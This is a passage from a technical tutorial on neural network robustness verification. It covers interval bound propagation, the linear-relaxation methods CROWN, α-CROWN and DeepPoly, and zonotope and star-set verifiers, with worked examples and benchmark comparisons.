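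ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so each of these activations σ maps the interval [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)]. For a function that both falls and rises, the rule must also evaluate the function at any turning point inside the interval. For example, the absolute value equals 1 and 2 at the endpoints of [−1, 2], but its minimum on that interval is 0, at the turning point x = 0.

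Most other operations need only small additions:

- Convolution is an affine map whose matrix has many zeros and repeats the same few weights. A program can apply the usual kernel and bias to the centres, and the kernel's absolute values, without the bias, to the radii.
- Max pooling outputs the largest of several values. The largest lower endpoint and the largest upper endpoint give its interval.
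- Residual addition adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. The lower endpoints add up and so do the upper ones, so the radii add as well.
- The product of two variable quantities takes its extremes at the ends of their intervals, because it is linear in each factor when the other stays fixed. The smallest and largest of the four endpoint products give the interval. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4] the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8].

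Products of this kind occur in attention layers and in DeepONet, a network that Faza and colleagues use for physical fields. DeepONet multiplies the outputs of two subnetworks and sums the results. If only one subnetwork has an uncertain input, the other's outputs are fixed numbers and the affine rule is enough.

For any box of inputs, each of these rules gives the smallest box that contains the operation's outputs, so any looseness in the final bounds comes from chaining the steps.

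### Soundness and cost

The proof that IBP is sound is by induction on the layers. Let B_0 be the input box and B_k the box that the rule for layer k produces from B_(k−1). The claim is that for every input x in B_0, the values in layer k lie in B_k. It holds for k = 0 by definition. If it holds for layer k − 1, the values of that layer at x form a point in B_(k−1). B_k contains the output of layer k at every point in B_(k−1), so the claim holds for layer k too. In a network with skip connections, the same induction applies to the operations in the order the network computes them. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which a computer's rounding can violate.

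*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) shows that if one box lies inside another, IBP's intervals for the smaller box lie inside its intervals for the larger one. Binary search over ε therefore also finds IBP's certified radius. When the box shrinks to a single point, the intervals shrink to the network's actual output. For every input that the network classifies correctly and without a tie, IBP can therefore certify some positive radius, though perhaps a tiny one.

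Each affine layer requires one multiplication by W and one by |W|, while an ordinary forward pass requires only the multiplication by W. The endpoint form takes four multiplications, so Gowal and colleagues use centres and radii for affine layers and switch to endpoints for activations. They estimate the total computation at about two forward passes.

Exact ranges take far more computation, since each output requires one minimisation and one maximisation. Faza and colleagues give a formula for the number of network runs needed when the network predicts a value at every point of a mesh. With 1,000 mesh points and 50 steps per optimisation problem, the formula gives 100,000 runs for one input box.

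### The example network at radius ε

Both inputs of the example network range over [−ε, ε], which has centre 0 and radius ε. The pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 therefore have centre 0 and radius 2ε. ReLU maps [−2ε, 2ε] to [0, 2ε], which has centre ε and radius ε. The last layer can then produce either the logits or, after merging, the margins.

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
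| h1 and h2 | [0, 2ε] | [0, 2ε] |
| y1 | [2.5, 2.5 + 2ε] | [2.5, 2.5 + 2ε] |
| y2 | [0, 6ε] | [0, 4ε] |
| y3 | [0, 2ε] | [0, 2ε] |
| y1 − y2, merged | [2.5 − 4ε, 2.5] | [2.5 − 2ε, 2.5] |
| y1 − y3, merged | [2.5 − 2ε, 2.5 + 2ε] | [2.5 − 2ε, 2.5 + 2ε] |

Class 2 limits the certified radius under both tests. Test A gives 2.5 − 6ε and a certified radius of 2.5/6, or about 0.417. Test B gives 2.5 − 4ε and a certified radius of 0.625. The true limit is 1.25, twice the radius that IBP certifies with Test B.

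### The dependency problem

The bound 2.5 − 4ε assumes that h1 and h2 both equal 2ε, but h1 reaches 2ε only at the input (ε, ε) and h2 only at (ε, −ε). An interval gives a neuron's extreme values without the inputs that produce them, so the next layer's bounds must cover every combination of values from the intervals. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. Baader and colleagues illustrate it with x − x for x in [0, 1]. The difference is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1].

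Merging the last layer removed one such error from the example. The remaining error comes from x2, which enters h1 with a plus sign and h2 with a minus sign. Where both neurons are active, the x2 terms cancel and h1 + h2 = 2·x1, but the intervals of h1 and h2 do not capture this cancellation.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give an exact formula for the loss in networks without activation functions. For weight matrices W_1 to W_L and an input box of radius ε, the radii of the outputs are

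- exact: |W_L ⋯ W_1| ε
- IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε

where ε stands for a vector with the radius in every coordinate. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which rules out any cancellation. In the part of the example where both neurons are active, the merged row for class 2 is (−1, −1) and the first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their product is (−2, 0), so the exact radius is 2ε. With absolute values first the product is (2, 2), and the radius becomes 4ε.

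Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius, which is ½ here. Both radii are proportional to ε, so a smaller box reduces the error but leaves the ratio unchanged. The same is true of a ReLU network on boxes small enough that no neuron switches between active and inactive.

IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if, for each input-output pair, the contributions through all the hidden neurons have the same sign. This severely restricts the product of the two weight matrices. If the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, the product has d² entries, but only 2d − 1 of their signs can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 of 10,000 signs.

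The looseness also depends on how a network computes its function. Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that compute it exactly. On the input interval [0, 1], IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one and the exact range [0, 1] for the other. Another pair is easy to check by hand on the input interval [−1, 1]:

- max(1 − x, 0) − max(−x, 0) has the interval [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]
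- 1 − max(1 − max(1 − x, 0), 0) has the interval [0, 1]

The first formula has the dependency problem because it computes two quantities from x and subtracts one from the other. The second avoids the problem because x appears only once and every later step has a single variable input.

Information can also be lost before the first layer, when a box replaces a set of inputs whose coordinates change together. Le and colleagues analyse a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's estimate of the signal's phase rotates all the received symbols by the same angle, but a box lets each symbol vary independently. Adding the shared rotation to the front of the network as a linear layer lowered their median error bound by up to 41%. For phase errors of up to 10 degrees, it raised the number of certified cases from 19 to 192. Their verifier keeps linear functions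 of the input from layer to layer, but IBP would gain little from the extra layer because it would immediately replace that layer's output with a box.

### How fast the intervals grow

A calculation with random weights shows how the error builds up over many layers. Suppose each layer has n inputs and its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a common starting point for training ReLU networks because it keeps the typical size of the signals steady from layer to layer. The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/n)·√(2/π) = 2/√(πn). An output radius is a sum of n terms, so the affine layer multiplies the expected radius by

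n · 2/√(πn) = 2√(n/π),

which is 11.3 for n = 100.

ReLU then halves the expected radius, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. Reversing the signs of all the weights into a neuron turns its interval [l, u] into [−u, −l], and with no bias the two cases are equally likely. After ReLU, the width is max(u, 0) − max(l, 0) in the first case and max(−l, 0) − max(−u, 0) in the second. These add up to u − l, so ReLU leaves half the width on average.

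An affine layer with n inputs followed by ReLU therefore multiplies the expected radius by √(n/π), or 5.6 for n = 100. Shi and colleagues measured a factor of 13.5 for n = 576 and a factor of 102 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs.

Some of this growth is real. The first affine layer's intervals are exact, so its pre-activations vary by about 11.3ε in each direction. In a box small enough that no neuron switches on or off, the same assumptions imply that the true radius stays near 11.3ε at every later layer, because random signs make most contributions cancel. But the IBP radius grows to about 64ε in the second layer, 360ε in the third and 2,000ε in the fourth. At ε = 8/255, the fourth-layer radius is about 64, while typical pre-activations are around 1. Similarly, Mao and colleagues prove that for linear networks with random weights, the tightness of IBP bounds falls polynomially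 with width and exponentially with depth.

Shi and colleagues also calculate that the initial weights must have variance 2π/n² instead of 2/n to keep the expected radius constant. For n = 100, this variance is 32 times smaller, and the variance of the ordinary signals then falls by the same factor in every layer. Residual connections also increase the radius. If the branch and the skipped input have equal radii, their sum has twice the radius, so ten such blocks in a row multiply it by 1,024.

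Training changes the weights, so these figures do not carry over directly to trained networks, but ordinary training does not solve the problem. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) write in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for ordinarily trained networks, verification succeeds on only a small percentage of the images that resist attack.

### Do networks with tight interval bounds exist?

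Since two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds, one might hope to find a well-behaved network for any task. Baader and colleagues prove that one always exists. Let Γ be a closed and bounded set of inputs, f a continuous function from Γ to the real numbers, and δ any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network N such that, for every box B inside Γ,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

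where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f over B, and N♯(B) is the interval that IBP computes for N on B. (The interval on the left is empty if u − l is less than 2δ.) One network satisfies this for all boxes at once. For boxes that consist of a single point, the theorem reduces to the classical result that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network clips its output, so even a very loose interval inside it adds at most the height of the slice to the error. At most four slices can contribute error, two at each end of the range. One illustration uses f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], with five slices and δ = 1.6. Over the box [−1, 1], the exact range of f is [−2, 2], and IBP gives [−2, 1.2]. The IBP interval leaves out some values of f because the network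 only approximates f, but it contains every output of the network.

The theorem does not provide a way to find such a network by training. The construction also uses a grid over the input space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes it impractical for images.

Mirman and colleagues prove a limit on interval bounds that applies to ReLU networks of any size. Their theorem concerns the points −2, 0 and 2, labelled −1, +1 and −1, with the sign of a network's output as its predicted label. No feed-forward ReLU network f has interval bounds f♯([x_i − ε, x_i + ε]) with the correct sign throughout for all three points x_i and every ε < 1. The boxes around neighbouring points meet at ε = 1, half the distance between the points.

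The proof assumes that such a network exists. The network must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it equals 0 at both −1 and 1. By the paper's central theorem, if a ReLU network gives the same output at two such inputs, the IBP result for some interval [a, b] strictly between them contains that output, which here is 0. Since [a, b] lies inside [−ε, ε] for some ε < 1, the IBP result for that larger interval also contains 0, which contradicts the assumption.

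The two theorems seem to disagree, but they put the choice of network at different points. Baader and colleagues fix the tolerance δ first and then choose a network for it. Mirman and colleagues ask for one network that works at every radius below 1, which leaves no tolerance at all. A simple family of networks shows how both can be true. For K ≥ 1 let

N_K(x) = 1 − K·max(x − t, 0) − K·max(−x − t, 0), with t = 1 − 1/K.

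Each N_K is positive exactly between −1 and 1, so it classifies the three boxes correctly at every radius below 1. On the middle box, the two subtracted terms reach their maxima at opposite ends, but IBP subtracts both maxima at once. For ε ≥ t its lower bound is 1 − 2K(ε − t), which is positive only if ε is below 1 − 1/(2K). IBP therefore certifies the middle point at radii below 0.5 for K = 1, 0.95 for K = 10 and 0.995 for K = 100. Increasing K brings this limit arbitrarily close to 1, but it stays below 1 for every K.

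A second theorem in the same paper holds at a fixed radius but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and +1. For any α between 0 and 1, if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, no such network can both output the exact label at each point and have interval bounds with the correct sign at radius α. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. Without the requirement on interval bounds, one hidden layer can classify any such set of points robustly. The theorem does not contradict Baader and colleagues, whose networks are deeper. Mirman and colleagues cite *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) for a proof that two hidden layers suffice.

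Mirman and colleagues present their results as explaining the large gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on image datasets. The three-point theorem supports this only weakly, since it excludes only the limiting case where neighbouring boxes meet. The size of the networks needed and the difficulty of finding them by training may well matter more, and neither theorem measures these.

### When intervals suffice

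IBP works well on very small boxes, and the weights show how small they have to be. ReLU never widens an interval, so IBP's lower bound on the margin over rival j is at least

m_j(x⁰) − ε·s_j,

where m_j(x⁰) is the margin at the reference input and s_j is the sum of row j in the product of the absolute weight matrices, with the margins merged into the last layer. IBP therefore certifies the input at every ε below the smallest ratio m_j(x⁰)/s_j. In the example both margins are 2.5 and both sums are 4, which gives 0.625 again. In a deep network s_j can be in the thousands or more, and the guaranteed radius may be far smaller than one brightness step.

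Interval bounds are nearly tight on networks trained with them, because training adjusts the weights to tighten the bounds. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues compared IBP on these networks with their much slower combination of exact and fallback solvers. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP alone left 68.44% of the test images uncertified or misclassified, and the slower solvers left 67.96%. At ε = 2/255 the difference was larger, with 55.88% for IBP and 49.98% for the solvers.

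For other networks, IBP is still useful as a quick first pass. Before a slower method starts, it can certify the easy inputs, eliminate some rival classes, and narrow down which neurons can be unstable. Le and colleagues call IBP the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods and note that its intervals often become useless on deep networks, but their verifier still begins by computing IBP intervals for every layer, then tightens them with linear bounds. The example network needs such a second stage for every ε from 0.625 up to 1.25, where the network is robust but IBP cannot prove it.

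## Tighter bounds: linear functions of the input

A tighter approach bounds each neuron from below and above with linear functions of the input that hold everywhere in the box. This reduces IBP's dependency problem. If two neurons depend on the same input coordinate, that coordinate appears in the bounds of both, and its terms can cancel when a later layer combines the neurons.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used this idea in a method called Fast-Lin, described in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) generalised Fast-Lin to CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019. It comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones. LeCates and Wu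 treat CROWN and DeepPoly as the same analysis. Kolter and Wong derived the Fast-Lin bounds from the dual of a linear program.

### Two lines for each ReLU

Suppose we have bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on the pre-activation z of a neuron with output h. If l ≥ 0, then h = z, and if u ≤ 0, then h = 0. Both are linear, so these neurons introduce no error. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs two lines:

- upper line: h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
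- lower line: h ≥ αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph on the interval. The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line. This is the tightest upper line, because any other must be at least as high at both ends and therefore at least as high in between.

The choice of α determines where the lower line is exact. With α = 0, it is exact for negative z but too low by up to u for positive z, while with α = 1, it is exact for positive z but too low by up to |l| for negative z.

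In the example network, both pre-activations range over [−2ε, 2ε], so the upper line is z/2 + ε. It is exact at both ends of the interval and too high by ε at z = 0.

### Substituting backwards from the margin

To bound a margin from below, the method starts at the output and works back to the input:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant, using the merged last layer.
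2. Replace each neuron's output by one of its lines: the lower line if its coefficient is positive, the upper line if it is negative. For a neuron that is always active or always inactive, use z or 0 instead.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only input coordinates remain. The result is a linear function a·x + b that is at most the margin everywhere in the box.
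5. Minimise this function over the box. The minimum is a·x⁰ + b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

The signs matter in step 2 because a negative coefficient turns an upper bound on h into a lower bound on the term. Terms cancel in step 3, when several neurons contribute to the coefficient of the same earlier neuron or input.

For a clipped box with centre c and radii r, the minimum in step 5 is a·c + b − Σ|a_i|r_i. Zhang and colleagues also cover other norms. For a Euclidean ball with centre c and radius ε, the minimum is a·c + b − ε‖a‖₂.

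Against class 2, the margin of the example network is 2.5 − h1 − h2. Both coefficients are negative, so both neurons take the upper line:

y1 − y2 ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + x2)/2 − ε − (x1 − x2)/2 − ε = 2.5 − 2ε − x1.

The x2 terms cancel, which they could not do in IBP. The largest x1 in the box is ε, so the lower bound is 2.5 − 3ε, compared with 2.5 − 4ε from IBP and an exact minimum of 2.5 − 2ε. The certified radius rises from 0.625 to about 0.833 (2.5/3), while the true limit is 1.25.

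The bound is sound because, at any input in the box, step 2 can only lower the value of the expression and step 3 leaves it unchanged. The final function therefore never exceeds the margin, so its minimum is a valid bound for Test B. This argument holds for every α between 0 and 1. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it as an induction over the layers in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*.

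### Intermediate bounds

The lines for a neuron depend on l and u, so the method needs bounds on every hidden pre-activation before it can bound the margin. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer. For the second, the method treats each pre-activation as an output of the network, substitutes backwards to the input, and computes a minimum and a maximum. Those bounds determine the second layer's lines, which the method uses to bound the third layer, and so on.

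Tighter intermediate bounds can remove a relaxation. Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer containing a neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 3.5. At ε = 1, IBP gives this pre-activation the interval [−3.5, 0.5], so the neuron counts as unstable. Backward substitution gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the pre-activation is at most −0.5. The neuron is therefore always inactive and outputs exactly 0.

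Most of the computation goes into these bounds. Zhang and colleagues put the total at order m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. Bounding all n neurons of one layer takes up to m products of n-by-n matrices, and this is repeated for each of the m layers. IBP takes only about mn² operations, fewer by a factor of mn, which is about 7,000 for seven layers of 1,024 neurons.

There are several ways to reduce this. LeCates and Wu's program Luna first runs IBP to find the unstable neurons, then starts backward passes only for those. The variant CROWN-IBP takes all intermediate bounds from IBP and substitutes backwards only once, from the output, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

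Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin's average certified radius with that of slower methods on 100 MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen rival class. For a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309, linear programs with the same kind of relaxation reached 0.0319, and the exact distance to the nearest counterexample averaged 0.0777. Fast-Lin's simple lines thus came close to the best radius that relaxing neurons one at a time could achieve, but that radius was less than half the true distance. With 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin averaged 0.0308 and took 0.16 seconds per image, while linear programming averaged 0.0339 and took 20.8 seconds.

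### Fixed rules for the slope

Fast-Lin sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The linear functions below and above an output then differ only in their constants, so the program needs to compute their coefficients only once.

CROWN chooses α for each neuron. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is

(1 − α)u²/2 + αl²/2,

where the first term is the area over positive z and the second the area over negative z. This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN uses α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. According to Le and colleagues, DeepPoly also picks whichever of the two slopes gives the smaller area.

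Minimising the area does not always give the best bound on the margin. In the example, the margin over class 3 is 2.5 + h1 − h2, so h1 takes the lower line and h2 the upper line:

y1 − y3 ≥ 2.5 − ε + (α − ½)x1 + (α + ½)x2.

The minimum over the box is 2.5 − ε − ε(|α − ½| + α + ½). This equals the exact minimum of the margin, 2.5 − 2ε, for α up to ½, and falls to 2.5 − 3ε at α = 1. Because u = |l| here, every slope gives the same area, and CROWN's rule as stated selects α = 1.

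| Method at ε = 1 | Slope α | Bound against class 2 | Bound against class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, merged | none | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, lower line flat | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast-Lin | ½ | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| CROWN | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exact minimum | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Against class 3, CROWN's bound is lower than IBP's. With α = 1, the linear function reaches its minimum at the input (−1, −1), where the lower line for h1 has the value −2, although a ReLU's output is never negative. IBP doesn't have this error because its interval for h1 starts at 0. With α = 0, the minimum is at (1, −1), where both lines are exact.

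A program can guard against such cases by computing both bounds and keeping the higher one. Luna's test suite checks that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on every test instance, but the example shows that without this safeguard they can be looser on some networks.

On average, CROWN's rule certifies larger radii than Fast-Lin's. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 images per network, again choosing rival classes at random and skipping misclassified images. For an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified radius rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, it rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is still under half a brightness step if pixels run from 0 to 1. CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image on the MNIST network and 16.7 on the CIFAR-10 network, using one processor core, about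 twice as long as Fast-Lin.

### Optimising the slopes

The best slope α for a neuron depends on the quantity the program is bounding, so a rule that uses only l and u cannot always find it. For the margin over class 3, α = 0 gave a better bound than α = 1. But α = 1 is better for h1 − (x1 + x2), which a residual connection could produce. At ε = 1, it gives a lower bound of 0, which is the true minimum, while α = 0 gives −2.

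Xu and colleagues made the slopes adjustable in 2021. Their method, α-CROWN, gives each unstable neuron its own slope α, computes the bound and its gradient with respect to all the slopes, and moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. After each step, it resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. In the example at ε = 1, the bound against class 3 is 1 − 2α + 0.5 when α is above ½, so its derivative is −2. Starting from CROWN's α = 1, a step of size 0.25 moves α to ½ and raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.5.

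Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the program can stop searching for good slopes after any step and still have a sound bound. A poor local optimum only makes the bound looser. Le and colleagues describe DeepPoly as the special case with no optimisation steps. Each additional step repeats the backward passes, so 20 steps take roughly 20 times as long as plain CROWN, plus the time for the derivatives.

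For each neuron, Luna keeps a separate slope α for every backward pass that reaches it, including the passes that compute intermediate bounds, and optimises all of these slopes together. It optimises the lower and upper output bounds separately. The upper output bound depends on α even though the ReLU's upper line is fixed, because a neuron with a negative coefficient takes its lower line.

Optimising everything for the final output may loosen some intermediate bounds if that improves the output bound for the moment, and the looser bounds can make more neurons unstable later. Luna therefore records the tightest intermediate bounds found so far and uses those in the next pass. It still calculates the derivatives as if it had used the newly computed bounds, so that the slopes that produced a loose bound can still improve.

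In the example, the bound against class 2 does not depend on α, because it uses the upper line for both neurons. It stays at 2.5 − 3ε. At the input (1, 0) with ε = 1, each upper line gives 1.5 while each neuron's output is 1, so the bound is lower than the true margin by 1. No relaxation that treats the two neurons separately can give a tighter bound.

Chiu and colleagues explain the remaining looseness more generally. They show that the best slopes would give the exact minimum of a layer's weighted output if its pre-activations could take any combination of values from their intervals. The error comes from drawing each neuron's lines as if all those combinations were possible, even when some are not. This error is worse for Euclidean balls, because the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

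### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers propagate a set forwards through the network instead of substituting backwards from the output. A zonotope is the set of points

c + Gξ, with every ξ_i between −1 and 1,

where c is its centre and the columns of the matrix G are called generators. The input box is a zonotope with one generator per coordinate. An affine layer maps c to Wc + b and G to WG, without error. The variables ξ keep their meaning from layer to layer, so contributions from the same input coordinate can cancel.

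For an unstable ReLU, the zonotope method DeepZ, from 2018, replaces the output by

h = λz + μ + μξ_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

As the new variable ξ_new moves from −1 to 1, h covers the strip between λz and λ(z − l), the two parallel lines used in Fast-Lin. Over a box the two methods give the same bounds, because minimising over ξ_new gives the same line as backward substitution does based on the coefficient's sign.

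In the example at ε = 1, λ = ½ and μ = ½. The inputs are x1 = ξ1 and x2 = ξ2, and the two neurons add ξ3 and ξ4. The margins become

- y1 − y2 = 1.5 − ξ1 − ½ξ3 − ½ξ4, at least −0.5
- y1 − y3 = 2.5 + ξ2 + ½ξ3 − ½ξ4, at least 0.5

which match Fast-Lin's bounds. The zonotope also lets h1 range over [−1, 2], so it contains negative values that the ReLU never outputs.

A star set has the same form, but it replaces the fixed range of the variables with a list of linear constraints on them. It can therefore represent the whole triangle defined by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line, so there is no lower slope to choose. For the same intermediate bounds, it is at least as tight as linear bounds with any slopes. However, finding the range of a neuron requires two linear programs, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values.

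*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses a special case of star sets in which the constraints are equations and each variable lies between −1 and 1.

| Representation | What it stores | What an unstable ReLU adds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | an interval and two linear expressions per neuron | two lines, one with a free slope |
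| Zonotope | a centre and a matrix of generators | one generator |
| Star set | a centre, generators and linear constraints | one variable and three inequalities |
| Constrained zonotope | a centre, generators and linear equations | four variables and three equations |

A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons therefore adds 4,000 variables and 3,000 equations to a constrained zonotope. Zhang and Xu point to methods that merge some of them but give looser bounds. Star sets can also give the exact image. For each unstable neuron, the program splits the set at z = 0 and applies the correct linear piece to each part, but the number of sets can grow exponentially.

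Several tools combine these representations. The descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collect from the developers show how:

- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, propagates batches of zonotopes on a graphics processor (GPU).
- PyRAT uses several kinds of zonotope and selects among them according to the benchmark.
- NNV starts with a loose star-set analysis, moves to a tighter one if that fails, and uses the exact version last where it is feasible.
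- nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also uses several levels of precision, and its developers have added linear bounds similar to those of DeepPoly.

In the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two tools built around α-CROWN, took the first two places, followed by PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum. The tools also differ in how they split queries and in their hardware (PyRAT and nnenum ran on a machine without a GPU), so these results do not rank the bounding methods.

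### Smooth activations

Backward substitution works with any activation function that has a line below it and a line above it on [l, u]. Sigmoid and tanh are convex for negative z and concave for positive z, which gives three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave. The chord between its endpoints is the lower line, and a tangent at any point of the interval can serve as the upper line.
- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex. The chord is the upper line and a tangent the lower line.
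- If l < 0 < u, the upper line passes through the left endpoint and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. The lower line passes through the right endpoint and touches it at some d ≤ 0. If no such tangent point lies within the interval, the chord takes its place.

The chord is usually invalid in the third case. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the chord is 0.69 at z = 1, below the curve's 0.73, and 0.31 at z = −1, above the curve's 0.27. A valid upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at about z = 0.92, with a slope of 0.204. There is no formula for the tangent point, so programs find it by binary search.

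Zhang and colleagues report that these activations take about 20% more time than ReLU. On three-layer MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified radius was 0.0258 for ReLU, 0.0212 for sigmoid and 0.0118 for tanh. Each activation had its own separately trained network, so the differences may come from the networks as much as from the bounding lines.

Some activations need only a small change to the ReLU lines. The image decoder that Le and colleagues verify uses PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned slope p instead of setting them to zero. For p between 0 and 1, the upper line joins (l, pl) to (u, u), and the lower line can have any slope from p to 1. Replacing PReLU with ReLU would have simplified verification but lowered the quality of the reconstructed images by up to 2.2 decibels.

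DeepPoly also covers max pooling, according to *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020). *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) applies DeepPoly to LSTMs, networks that process sequences such as speech. LSTMs are harder to bound because they multiply the outputs of different activation functions.

### Attention layers

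Attention layers, the main component of Transformers, compute products of vectors that both depend on the input, pass the results through softmax, and multiply the softmax weights by a third set of vectors. A product xy is not linear, but planes can bound it. If x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

For x in [−1, 2] and y in [3, 4], the lower plane for the product xy is 3x − y + 3. It equals xy at three corners of the rectangle and is too low by 3 at the fourth, (2, 4). In general, the largest error is the product of the two interval widths, so halving both widths divides it by four. The inequality (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper plane in the same way.

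Softmax consists of exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are convex, so chords bound them from above and tangents from below, and the planes bound the product. The errors accumulate across these steps, which makes tight bounds difficult to get over wide boxes. Library support also varies. The report by Kaulen and colleagues describes auto_LiRPA as supporting Transformers and PyRAT as supporting softmax, while LeCates and Wu list softmax and products of variables as future work for Luna.

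### Memory and repeated queries

The intermediate passes require a lot of memory as well as time. A convolutional layer with 32 channels on a CIFAR-10 image can have 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 neurons. A full matrix of coefficients between two such layers has about 1.07 billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and the method needs one matrix for lower bounds and another for upper bounds. The final pass needs far less memory because it has only nine rows, one for each rival class.

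Programs save memory by leaving out stable neurons and storing only the patch of the image that each convolutional neuron depends on. α-CROWN needs more memory because automatic differentiation has to keep intermediate results from the whole calculation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) divides the work among several GPUs.

Once a program has the linear functions, it can evaluate them on a smaller box with little extra computation. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) timed both methods on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 were unstable. Recomputing all bounds took 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored functions on a smaller box took 0.3 seconds. The stored functions remain valid on the smaller box, although new lines for the narrower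 intervals would be tighter. The time saved is useful when a verifier splits a query into many parts. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a GPU can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once.

### Current libraries and measured bounds

The most widely used implementation of α-CROWN is auto_LiRPA, a Python library built on PyTorch that computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++ so that verifiers in other languages could use the same analysis without starting Python. They compared the two libraries on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 contest, with 20 optimisation steps and a limit of 300 seconds per query. The table shows seven of these, run on an A100 GPU. Width is the average length of the output intervals, and each pair of values lists Luna first. The input regions come from the contest's queries, so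 there is no single ε.

| Benchmark | Queries | Varying inputs | Network parameters | Width | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 185 | 5 | 13,000 | 863.74 / 879.27 | 3.9 / 13.1 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,046 | 30 | 4,000 | 18.82 / 18.82 | 2.3 / 8.4 |
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 60 | 4 | 203,000 | 43.44 / 48.35 | 5.0 / 11.9 |
| MetaRoom (camera images) | 100 | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 12.78 / 13.17 | 3.1 / 9.1 |
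| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 200 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 4.23 / 4.23 | 13.3 / 25.4 |
| CORA (images) | 60 | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 12,073 / 12,068 | 5.3 / 11.9 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 293.12 / 303.24 | 14.5 / 21.2 |

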